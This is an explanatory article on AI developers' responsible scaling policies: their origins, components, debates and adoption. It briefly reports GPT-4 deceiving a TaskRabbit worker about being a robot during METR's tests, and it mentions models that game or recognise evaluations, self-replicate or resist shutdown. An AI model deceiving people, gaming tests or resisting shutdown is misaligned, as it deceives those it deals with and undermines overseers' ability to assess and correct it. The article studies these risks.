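# Responsible scaling policies: their origins, the part played by outside experts, and how developers' commitments compare

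## What a responsible scaling policy is

In a responsible scaling policy, a company that builds advanced AI models states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, what protections each ability would require, and what it will do if those protections are not ready. Most of the text concerns models that do not exist yet. The policies mainly cover catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical computer systems, and only a few developers include everyday harms such as discrimination.

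The name and original definition come from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Under that definition, a developer specifies the level of AI capability it is prepared to handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable until those measures improve. In AI, "scaling" usually means training bigger models with more computing power, but METR also counted better tools, better prompting and further training of an existing model, any of which can give a model abilities it lacked when the company last tested it.

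### Training, internal use and release

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model's outputs become useful. Anyone who copies the weights can, with enough hardware, run the model without the developer's knowledge or consent.

Companies usually release a model to the public some time after training it, and their own staff use it in between. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research, where staff train and test a model in sealed-off computing environments, then internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and then external deployment, where outside people and organisations get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Many developers release a model by selling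 access over the internet while keeping the weights to themselves, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, which nobody can then withdraw.

A developer can attach a duty to any of these points, including the start of training. In late 2026, Anthropic attached one to the start of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights.

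### The five components, worked through one case

METR listed five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. They share a conditional form: if a model can do X, then Y must be in place first. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer whose author had worked with METR on the idea, explains that if the protections are late, the developer delays deployment or development until they are ready. METR illustrated the form with biological weapons, and the primer works through a closely related case in more detail.

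**Limits** are observations about a model that would indicate that it is, or may well be, unsafe to keep scaling. METR notes that someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today and might cause a pandemic with it. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it this way. A model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work would make the expertise widely available.

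METR defined the line little more precisely than that. The Carnegie Endowment primer is more specific and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. A model crosses the line if, as an interactive adviser, it gives a malicious person a substantial chance (the primer suggests above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The hypothetical person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise in the subject. The primer does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. A line of this kind is called a capability threshold, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with what they could do without it.

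**Protections** are the measures a developer needs to contain the danger, and METR named two for this case. First, the developer must make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to help with a biological weapon. It might restrict use, monitor it, or train the model to refuse, but whatever method it chooses must be very reliable. Second, the developer's information security must be strong enough for it to be confident that no malicious actor could steal the model's weights.

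Refusal training and security each do little without the other. Someone who steals a model's weights can undo its refusal training, so even a model that refuses every harmful request is dangerous once stolen. Perfect security doesn't stop a customer from using the ordinary interface to find a "jailbreak", a pattern of dialogue that gets a model to break its rules. When the Carnegie Endowment published its primer in September 2024, jailbreaks could get models to cooperate with nearly any task.

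**Evaluation** covers the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly. In the ideal experiment for biological weapons, one group of novices would get money, basic equipment and the model, and a second group would get the same things without the model. Both would try to make and release a weapon, and testers would count the successes in each group. Since nobody can run this experiment, testers use substitutes. They can have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or they can ask the model biology questions, which is quick.

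The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but correct answers do not settle whether it would. Testers also have to make a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance, called elicitation, because a better prompt or an added tool may reveal an ability that a less thorough test missed. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore recommends a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

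**Response** is what the developer does when a model goes past the limit and a protection is missing. METR wrote that if the developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even for use by its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and develop no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

METR called for strong security before a developer builds the model, and for monitoring and restrictions before the developer deploys it, because theft and misuse come about differently. Misuse requires access, so a developer can prevent it for the time being by giving nobody access while engineers work on the restrictions. But the weights are worth stealing from the moment they exist, whether or not the model is released.

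This leaves a gap if a company discovers the ability only after training and its security is too weak, because it already has a model it cannot properly guard. The Carnegie Endowment primer is stricter and says such a developer should not even store the model. In practice, that probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

A developer with both protections in place may continue. METR expected the dangerous ability to arrive together with very beneficial ones, such as in medical research, and saw no reason to give those up if the company could block the harmful use and keep the weights from terrorists. For abilities that nobody yet knows how to contain, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause.

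**Accountability** concerns whether the developer follows its policy as written. METR's illustration does not cover this, but the same example shows the problem, because the company that hopes to sell the model also runs the biology tests, interprets the results and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. METR asked for ways for interested parties to verify that a developer was keeping its commitments, opportunities for outside criticism, and some assurance that the developer would not change the policy hastily or in secret.

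The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains several measures of this type. Anthropic committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, letting staff report possible breaches to that officer anonymously, and publishing key materials about its evaluations. For example, a staff biologist who thought colleagues had passed a model on its weapons tests too easily could report this to the officer.

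### Why the idea was meant to suit both sides

METR hoped responsible scaling policies would win over two groups who agree on little else. One thinks AI could be extremely dangerous and wants something like a moratorium on its development. The other thinks it is too early to worry, and that people need to build more advanced systems before they can understand the threats. Both can support a conditional promise without first agreeing on when, or whether, dangerous abilities will arrive, because each can expect to be proved right. If the abilities are close, the tests will find them and the developer will stop or add protections. If they are far off or imaginary, the developer runs some tests and otherwise carries on as before.

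METR qualified this argument with the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" Tests that miss the ability would fail the worried group, while constant false alarms would fail the other. Looking back on two and a half years with its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes do not establish that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It also conceded that its uncertainty made its case weak when it asked other companies and governments to act. This weakens the original argument considerably, because it relied on test results to persuade people.

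Some people in each group were never going to accept the bargain. The Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges that the framework may never be cautious enough for those who think the danger is huge and imminent, because no test can completely rule out a dangerous ability. METR revised its page in October 2023 after readers worried that it appeared to offer conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, worldwide pause. In the other group, some people doubt that weighing the costs and benefits of a new technology in advance is ever useful.

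A more mundane benefit, which does not depend on either view, is easier planning. A company that has written down which protections it will need, and at what level of model ability, can estimate when its models will reach that level and hire security staff in time.

### How a policy differs from a law, a test result and a usage policy

These documents began as voluntary promises. METR described them as a first step that companies could take by themselves and wrote that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. The opening sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the word "voluntary". The distinction between voluntary and required has since become less clear, because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Under that law,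 the state can require a company to have thresholds, but the company still defines them. Where legal requirements differ from its policy or go beyond it, Anthropic addresses them in separate documents.

A safety test produces a finding about one model, and the developer's policy determines what the developer must do about it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an announcement of September 2026, provides an example. OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack them, even in a wide range of well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. This finding created a need for stronger safeguards because of a threshold in OpenAI's policy. If another company got the same result but had no threshold for cyberattacks in its policy, that policy would not require it to respond.

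A usage policy contains rules for customers. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* describes a revision of Anthropic's usage policy, in force from November 2026, that restricts weapons development, election interference, unauthorised surveillance and needless cruelty towards the company's models. A safety policy applies to the developer itself, which breaks it by releasing a model without the safeguards it promised. The two overlap, because catching customers who break the usage policy is one way a developer prevents misuse.

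### Names

METR called the kind of policy it proposed a *responsible scaling policy* (RSP), and Anthropic is the only large developer that kept the name. The general term for any such policy, whatever its author calls it, is *frontier safety policy*, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, shows how far the vocabulary had spread by December 2025.

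| Developer | Title of its policy | Its terms for thresholds or risk levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability Thresholds |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | High and Critical capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Moderate, high and critical risk thresholds |
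| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Low, medium, high and critical risk levels |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Critical Capability Thresholds |

Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "critical", while OpenAI uses the word only for the higher of its two. At the lower threshold, High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before a model is released and suitable security during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

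In Anthropic's system of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "ASL-3" refers to a set of safeguards against misuse and theft, which Anthropic first applied to some of its models in May 2025. Readers can easily mistake the term for a grade of danger because its name imitates the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

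## How the idea grew out of tests for dangerous capabilities

METR tested models before it proposed any policy. In early 2023 it was still ARC Evals, a team inside the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. It wanted to know whether either model could keep itself running without its developer. METR calls this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. A model that has it can acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles.

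METR explained the worry by comparing such a model to a computer worm. Most worms spread through flaws in software. A worm built on a capable model could also trick people into letting it in. Millions of copies might end up carrying out cybercrime or misinformation campaigns, and if even a few people helped the worm, shutting it down might be impractical.

### The tests on GPT-4 and Claude

A language model only produces text, so METR needed a way for it to act. METR wrote a program that sent the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, along with the types of action available. The program carried out the action the model chose and reported the result, and the model then chose the next action. A human watched and could step in. METR announced its first public report on the method in *ARC Evals new report evaluating language model agents* (August 2023), where it called the work a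 pilot study.

In one well-known test, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

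The versions of GPT-4 that METR tested were ineffective at replicating on their own, and Anthropic reported that a model similar to Claude 2 had fallen clearly short of its threshold for dangerous autonomy. Neither result is strong evidence of safety. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, METR had early access to several versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further), so a group with the weights might have got more out of the model. METR later wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that these were informal pilots, that nobody should think of it as having audited either model, and that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight.

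If GPT-4 had succeeded, METR could have warned OpenAI, which would then have had to work out a response with the model nearly finished. By July 2023 a number of AI companies had promised the White House that they would test for self-replication, but a promise to test does not settle what to do after a bad result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in a speech that November (Anthropic, *UK AI Safety Summit*). He asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous new power, such as firing a rocket boost. The maker would need to check for such powers often and have a procedure to follow when it found one.

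### From test results to company decisions

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) described where such tests could fit into a company's decisions. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, who later became the main designer of responsible scaling policies.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" separates what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and calls for tests of both. It lists nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, deception, weapons acquisition and the self-replication that METR had tested for. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it acted against its developer's intentions. This assumption is useful because it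 lets a developer respond to a worrying ability without first proving that anyone plans to abuse it. It also suits the state of the science, since the paper predicts that tests of a model's inclinations will be the hardest to build.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers use the test results to guide decisions about training, release, security and reporting. Before a big training run, the developer would test weaker models and try to forecast what the bigger one could do. If the results were worrying enough, it should delay the run, or pause one already under way, while it studied the cause, changed its training methods or settled for a smaller model. They also advised developers not to give customers or investors firm release dates. Finally, they recommended that frontier developers write internal policies for running these tests, reporting the results and responding to them.

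This was most of a responsible scaling policy, four months before the first one was published. However, they did not state a level of ability at which a particular protection becomes compulsory. They wrote that test results would "inform (or bind)" important decisions, but a responsible scaling policy is supposed to settle which of the two they do. They were more demanding than the companies later were in suggesting that, once regulation had matured, a developer might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator before starting a risky training run.

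The paper also describes how tests can fail. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance, so an early test would have underestimated it. A model that recognises a test could deliberately behave well. If developers train a model to pass the tests, a good score no longer means much, which the paper compares to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Tests can also do harm, as in the paper's example of METR's deceptive message to the TaskRabbit worker. The paper concludes that testing is necessary but not sufficient.

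### Who designed the policies

METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of responsible scaling policies, and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, at the time, and Painter is now METR's president. METR also acknowledges the many people who had worked on similar ideas.

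Anthropic gives the same account. It wrote in the first version of its policy that the commitments followed the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", and it credited METR with originating the approach in its launch announcement. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general description, but the two organisations had been working together before either text appeared.

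METR had tested Claude, given Anthropic substantial advice on the policy, and helped develop the replication tests that Anthropic would use on later models. Few other groups had the expertise to do this, but METR was so involved in writing the first policy that it was not well placed to criticise it independently. METR was also still part of the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, it announced its plan to leave on the day Anthropic's policy took effect, and took its present name on 4 December.

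### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Version 1.0 of the policy covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, and each level added to the precautions of the one below.

| Level | Models it covered | Security of the weights | Conditions for use |
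|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless ones, such as a language model from 2018 or a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable or too ordinary to add much risk; Anthropic put Claude 2 here | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, detection of misuse |
| ASL-3 | Those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of self-replication | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights, states only at significant expense | World-class experts try hard to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and fail |
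| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. The first was to increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of this comparison to avoid a race to the bottom, in which a rival's release of something dangerous would make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same. The second was to score 50 percent overall on a set of replication tasks, which Anthropic had developed in consultation with Christiano and METR. Within a few months, the ability METR had explored in informal pilots had become a numerical trigger in a company's policy.

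Anthropic also counted abilities that a model did not yet show but could gain through further work costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost. Removing refusal training costs less than that, so a model that refused every question about weapons could still be classed as ASL-3. On paper, this addressed the main weakness of the GPT-4 tests, in which METR had been unable to train the model further.

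The comparison with biosafety has limits, which Anthropic acknowledged. The highest biosafety levels cover specific, existing pathogens, so scientists can study the organism before writing the rules for handling it. The higher AI Safety Levels covered systems that nobody had built, and Anthropic described the exercise as "building the airplane while flying it". A laboratory also normally knows which organism it will receive, whereas an AI developer may discover what its model can do only after making it. Anthropic therefore promised to test during training, with a safety margin. It later conceded that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin.

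Anthropic could not define all the levels in advance, so it promised to define ASL-4, and the tests for its warning signs, before training its first ASL-3 model, then define ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model, and so on. It guessed early on that an ASL-4 model might be the primary source of national security risk in some area, be able to replicate in the real world and resist being shut down, or greatly speed up a malicious group's AI research. Some of the safeguards might depend on unsolved research problems, such as how to show, by examining a model's internal workings, that it is unlikely to do something catastrophic.

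This was sensible, since detailed rules for ASL-5 written in 2023 would have been mostly guesswork. But it meant Anthropic would be writing the rules for its next level while preparing to train models that might reach it. By version 3.4, in July 2026, Anthropic had put its notes on the levels in an appendix.

Anthropic's other large promise was to pause training or delay a release whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, the company called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

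### The dispute of October 2023

The fiercest critics thought AI was more dangerous than the policies implied. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss catastrophic risks from AI. LessWrong's index page *Responsible Scaling Policies* lists a post called *RSPs are pauses done right* directly above one called *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*.

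Some critics feared that the policies would displace regulation. One commenter called them a route to regulatory capture, in which companies lobby governments to enforce a framework they invented, creating a perception of safety without the substance. Another thought the British government wanted something to show the public. If the companies offered a weak scheme, ministers could adopt it, announce that they had acted, and use up the limited political attention available for a stricter one. This critic also objected that a developer could continue development until tests revealed a danger, whereas a regulator might require it to show beforehand that continuing was safe.

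METR's original September text, preserved in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" and a "pragmatic middle ground". Someone who wanted a moratorium could easily take that as advice to settle for less. The text gave regulation too little prominence, but it did name regulation as a possible longer-term goal and described the voluntary policies as a testbed for it.

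On 26 October METR rewrote the opening. It now claimed that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce risk compared with "business as usual", and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It also replaced "pragmatic middle ground" with "broad appeal". In September, METR had written that adopting a policy should reliably signal that a developer "will in fact" notice when scaling became too dangerous. It now wrote that adoption should "ideally" signal how likely the developer was to notice. METR kept the five components unchanged. It added that its staff held varying views on regulation and pauses, and linked to separate statements by Christiano and Beth Barnes, who led the group.

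In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) agreed with the critics on much. He thought that not every company would adopt a voluntary policy, that oversight would be inadequate, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would choose for themselves. He wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. But he expected the policies to make regulation easier, by giving regulators working examples to learn from and lending legitimacy to the idea that serious precautions may be necessary. If he had expected them to make regulation harder, he would have had significant reservations about the project.

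He thought a lasting, properly enforced worldwide pause in AI development that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce risk more than company policies could, but he considered one unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about the effects of pausing large training runs only in the West, because chip production would continue, allowing faster progress later, and some development would move to countries with laxer rules.

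Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, went further, writing that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause now, possibly lasting decades. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built AI that powerful soon and on roughly the current path. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training larger models even without an international agreement, but he would have opposed a pause by executive order that was spottily enforced and that the next administration might reverse. He supported company policies because he thought far more people would accept a pause triggered by stated conditions than an immediate one. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

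Karnofsky responded to the worry about regulation by arguing that politicians who wanted to go beyond the industry's proposals would treat them as a minimum. If politicians did not want to go further, he argued, conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major gain. This argument leaves out the case the critics had in mind, in which politicians are undecided about how much regulation they want and a respectable-looking industry scheme makes them more likely to choose less.

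Nobody could have settled this in October 2023, when Anthropic's policy, the first from a major AI company, was about a month old. Christiano said that he was not an expert on policy and was relying partly on the impressions of people who knew more. The British government had already begun to advocate "responsible capability scaling", which Christiano could take as a sign that the idea was reaching regulators and his critics could take as a sign that regulators were picking up the industry's framework.

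The critics' stronger argument was that time was short. METR expected companies to draft policies, outsiders to compare and criticise them, and regulators eventually to borrow from the results. But Amodei had predicted that AI systems were likely to enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. If he was right, there was little time for gradual experimentation. That was a reason to regulate while companies developed their policies, as Christiano and Karnofsky also wanted, but it doesn't show that companies should have waited.

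The critics' strongest objection concerned the tests. One complained that METR's supporters spoke of precautions conditional on risks, when they could only be conditional on risks that somebody noticed. A test might show that a model was dangerous, but not that it was safe. People in METR's field had already accepted this. Christiano had put his name to much the same warning in May, and Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model could do. Setting a low threshold for action helps if a test slightly underestimates a model's abilities, but not if the testers never think of the relevant danger.

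Christiano, however, thought it well over 90 percent likely that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He also thought that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He gave reasons for both figures but no calculation, and a commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called the tenfold claim "wild", arguing that much of the variation in outcomes comes from how hard the underlying problem turns out to be. Even on Christiano's figures, a lot of danger would remain. He conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1 percent risk of extinction, and he doubted whether "responsible scaling policy" was the right name.

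His criticisms of Anthropic's policy were more specific than most of his opponents'. He called the company's tests extremely rough and preliminary, and wanted audits that would let outsiders trust its security. He also noted that Anthropic's board could approve changes to the policy without effective independent oversight. Anthropic had also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

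## Which developers have published a policy, and what led them to

In October 2023, Anthropic was the only major developer that had published a responsible scaling policy. By March 2025, METR counted twelve developers with one. Most of the others published theirs within a few weeks of each other, around a deadline they had accepted at or after a summit in Seoul. METR's count was still twelve that December. Since then, several of these companies have rewritten their policies, and California has begun to require the largest developers to publish one.

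### The British request of 2023

In September 2023 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked several leading AI companies to describe their safety policies ahead of a summit at Bletchley Park that November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs on 27 October. In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK Government said it wanted more transparency and hoped companies would learn from each other's practices.

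The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine areas the government had asked about, beginning with responsible capability scaling. This was METR's idea under a slightly different name. A company following it would also say in advance whom it would notify if it found one of the risks. Other suggestions were that companies hire outsiders to attack their systems and tell people when AI had made or altered content. The government said companies did not have to adopt any of this.

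The government said that several companies were already putting capability scaling into practice, although only Anthropic had published a policy. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six answers with the government's 42 recommended practices and concluded that the companies fell short. The comparison was demanding because the government released its recommendations on the same day as the companies released their answers.

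The request put the idea of a threshold into a government document and led six companies to write publicly about their safety work. However, a company could satisfy it by describing what it already did. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all answered, but a year later they still had no policy, and none of them was among the three companies whose detailed policies METR compared that year.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR's first comparison

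OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both dates come from a March 2026 copy of METR's index of policies, kept on Longterm Wiki as *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both count as having published by choice, because neither had publicly pledged to publish such a policy and no law required one. They had some encouragement, though, since a rival had already published. OpenAI's framework also came out about a month after the Bletchley summit, and Google DeepMind's came out in the same month as the next summit.

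In August 2024, the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared these two policies with Anthropic's and identified features that all three shared. The third edition, published in December 2025, compared twelve policies on nine elements, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights, and how a company revises its policy. METR notes whether each element is present and quotes the relevant passages, but does not grade the policies.

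METR has a stake in the subject because it proposed the idea of responsible scaling policies, has written example policies (which it says are illustrations, not recommendations), and offers to support companies considering a policy. It also says that including a document in its index does not mean it endorses the contents.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. They included American companies such as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, as well as Mistral AI, G42, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four more joined later. The British government last added names to its page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

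The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. A policy brief on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates that summit to February 2025. In the framework, each company would set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate protections. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no protection could keep the risk below the threshold.

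The commitments fall under three outcomes, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The first is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage the risks of developing and deploying frontier models. The second concerns accountability within the company, and the third concerns its openness to outsiders, including governments.

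This was much closer to a responsible scaling policy than anything in the Bletchley request, and it set a deadline. But it was voluntary, each company chose its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for publishing nothing.

### The rush before the French summit

Meta published its first policy on 3 February 2025, and Microsoft followed on 8 February. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, probably published that same week, because METR's list puts them between Meta and Microsoft and seems to run in order of publication. Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA come after Microsoft on the list. Google DeepMind also issued the second version of its policy in February, and by March METR had counted twelve policies.

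xAI did very little to get onto the list. xAI (2025) called its February text a first draft and expected it to apply only to future models "not currently in development". The draft therefore covered no model that xAI had released or was working on at the time. xAI also said that it planned to publish an updated version within three months. The *Risk Management Framework* that xAI published without the "draft" label carries the date 20 August, six months later.

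The timing is good evidence that the deadline mattered. Microsoft and Meta told the British government about their safety work in October 2023, went more than a year without a policy of this kind, and then published within a week of each other. The timing is weaker evidence about what would have happened without a pledge, because companies chose whether to sign, and those already planning a policy had less reason to refuse.

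The table covers the twelve companies that METR lists as having published a policy. "Pledge" marks a signatory whose first policy appeared after the Seoul summit. The company may not have given the pledge as its reason, and one that joined late may have published before signing. December 2025 in the third column is the date of METR's comparison, and the company may have revised its policy since.

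| Developer | First published | Latest known version | Occasion of first policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Choice |
| OpenAI | December 2023, as a trial version | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Choice, after Bletchley |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Choice, shortly before Seoul |
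| Magic | Probably between May 2024 and February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy (December 2025) | Pledge |
| Naver | Probably between May 2024 and February 2025 | AI Safety Framework (December 2025) | Pledge |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Pledge |
| G42 | Probably 3–8 February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Framework (December 2025) | Pledge |
| Cohere | Probably 3–8 February 2025 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (December 2025) | Pledge |
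| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework (December 2025) | Pledge |
| Amazon | Probably February or March 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework (December 2025) | Pledge |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) | Pledge |
| NVIDIA | Probably February or March 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment (December 2025) | Pledge |

### Developers without a policy

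Eight signatories are missing from the table. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published no framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. The other two, IBM and Samsung, published documents that METR mentions but does not count. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, without a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on a device, such as a phone.

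Of the twenty companies on METR's list, twelve had published a policy, six had nothing, and two had something else. Twenty is also the number of companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so every company on the list had signed. METR built its index around those commitments and could have missed a policy from a developer that never signed. None of the Chinese signatories published a policy, and Mistral, a French company, missed a deadline tied to a summit in France.

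More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no public framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). The index, which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, two large Chinese developers that had not signed at Seoul.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have instead signed a set of Chinese commitments published in 2024 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Signatories agree to prioritize safety and reliability testing, including in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. These shared promises are general and don't specify what DeepSeek would do if it found that one of its models could help a novice make a biological weapon.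 The Future of Life Institute lists them only for reference.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute that trains its own models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework offers developers of general-purpose AI guidance on identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks. A Chinese company can use it as a starting point for its own policy, but the framework does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

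### Revised policies and the new legal duty

Companies that already had policies kept revising them. METR's index for November 2026 lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Meta made a small revision in July 2025 and published version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks and works out how they might lead to harm.

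Some of this activity is due to California's SB 53, most of which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a developer must publish a framework if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company with lower revenue can therefore train a model that large without having to publish a framework.

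To prepare for a California law, Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced on 19 December 2025 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). It also kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy in place. According to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy set no capability threshold for cyberattacks.

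xAI replaced its policy. On 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a framework under a new title, with a statement near the top that it complies with the Californian law. By June 2026 xAI (2026) had also taken terminology from the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show they are meeting the EU's AI Act. A company that first published a draft at the time of a summit deadline was now revising it to suit lawmakers on two continents.

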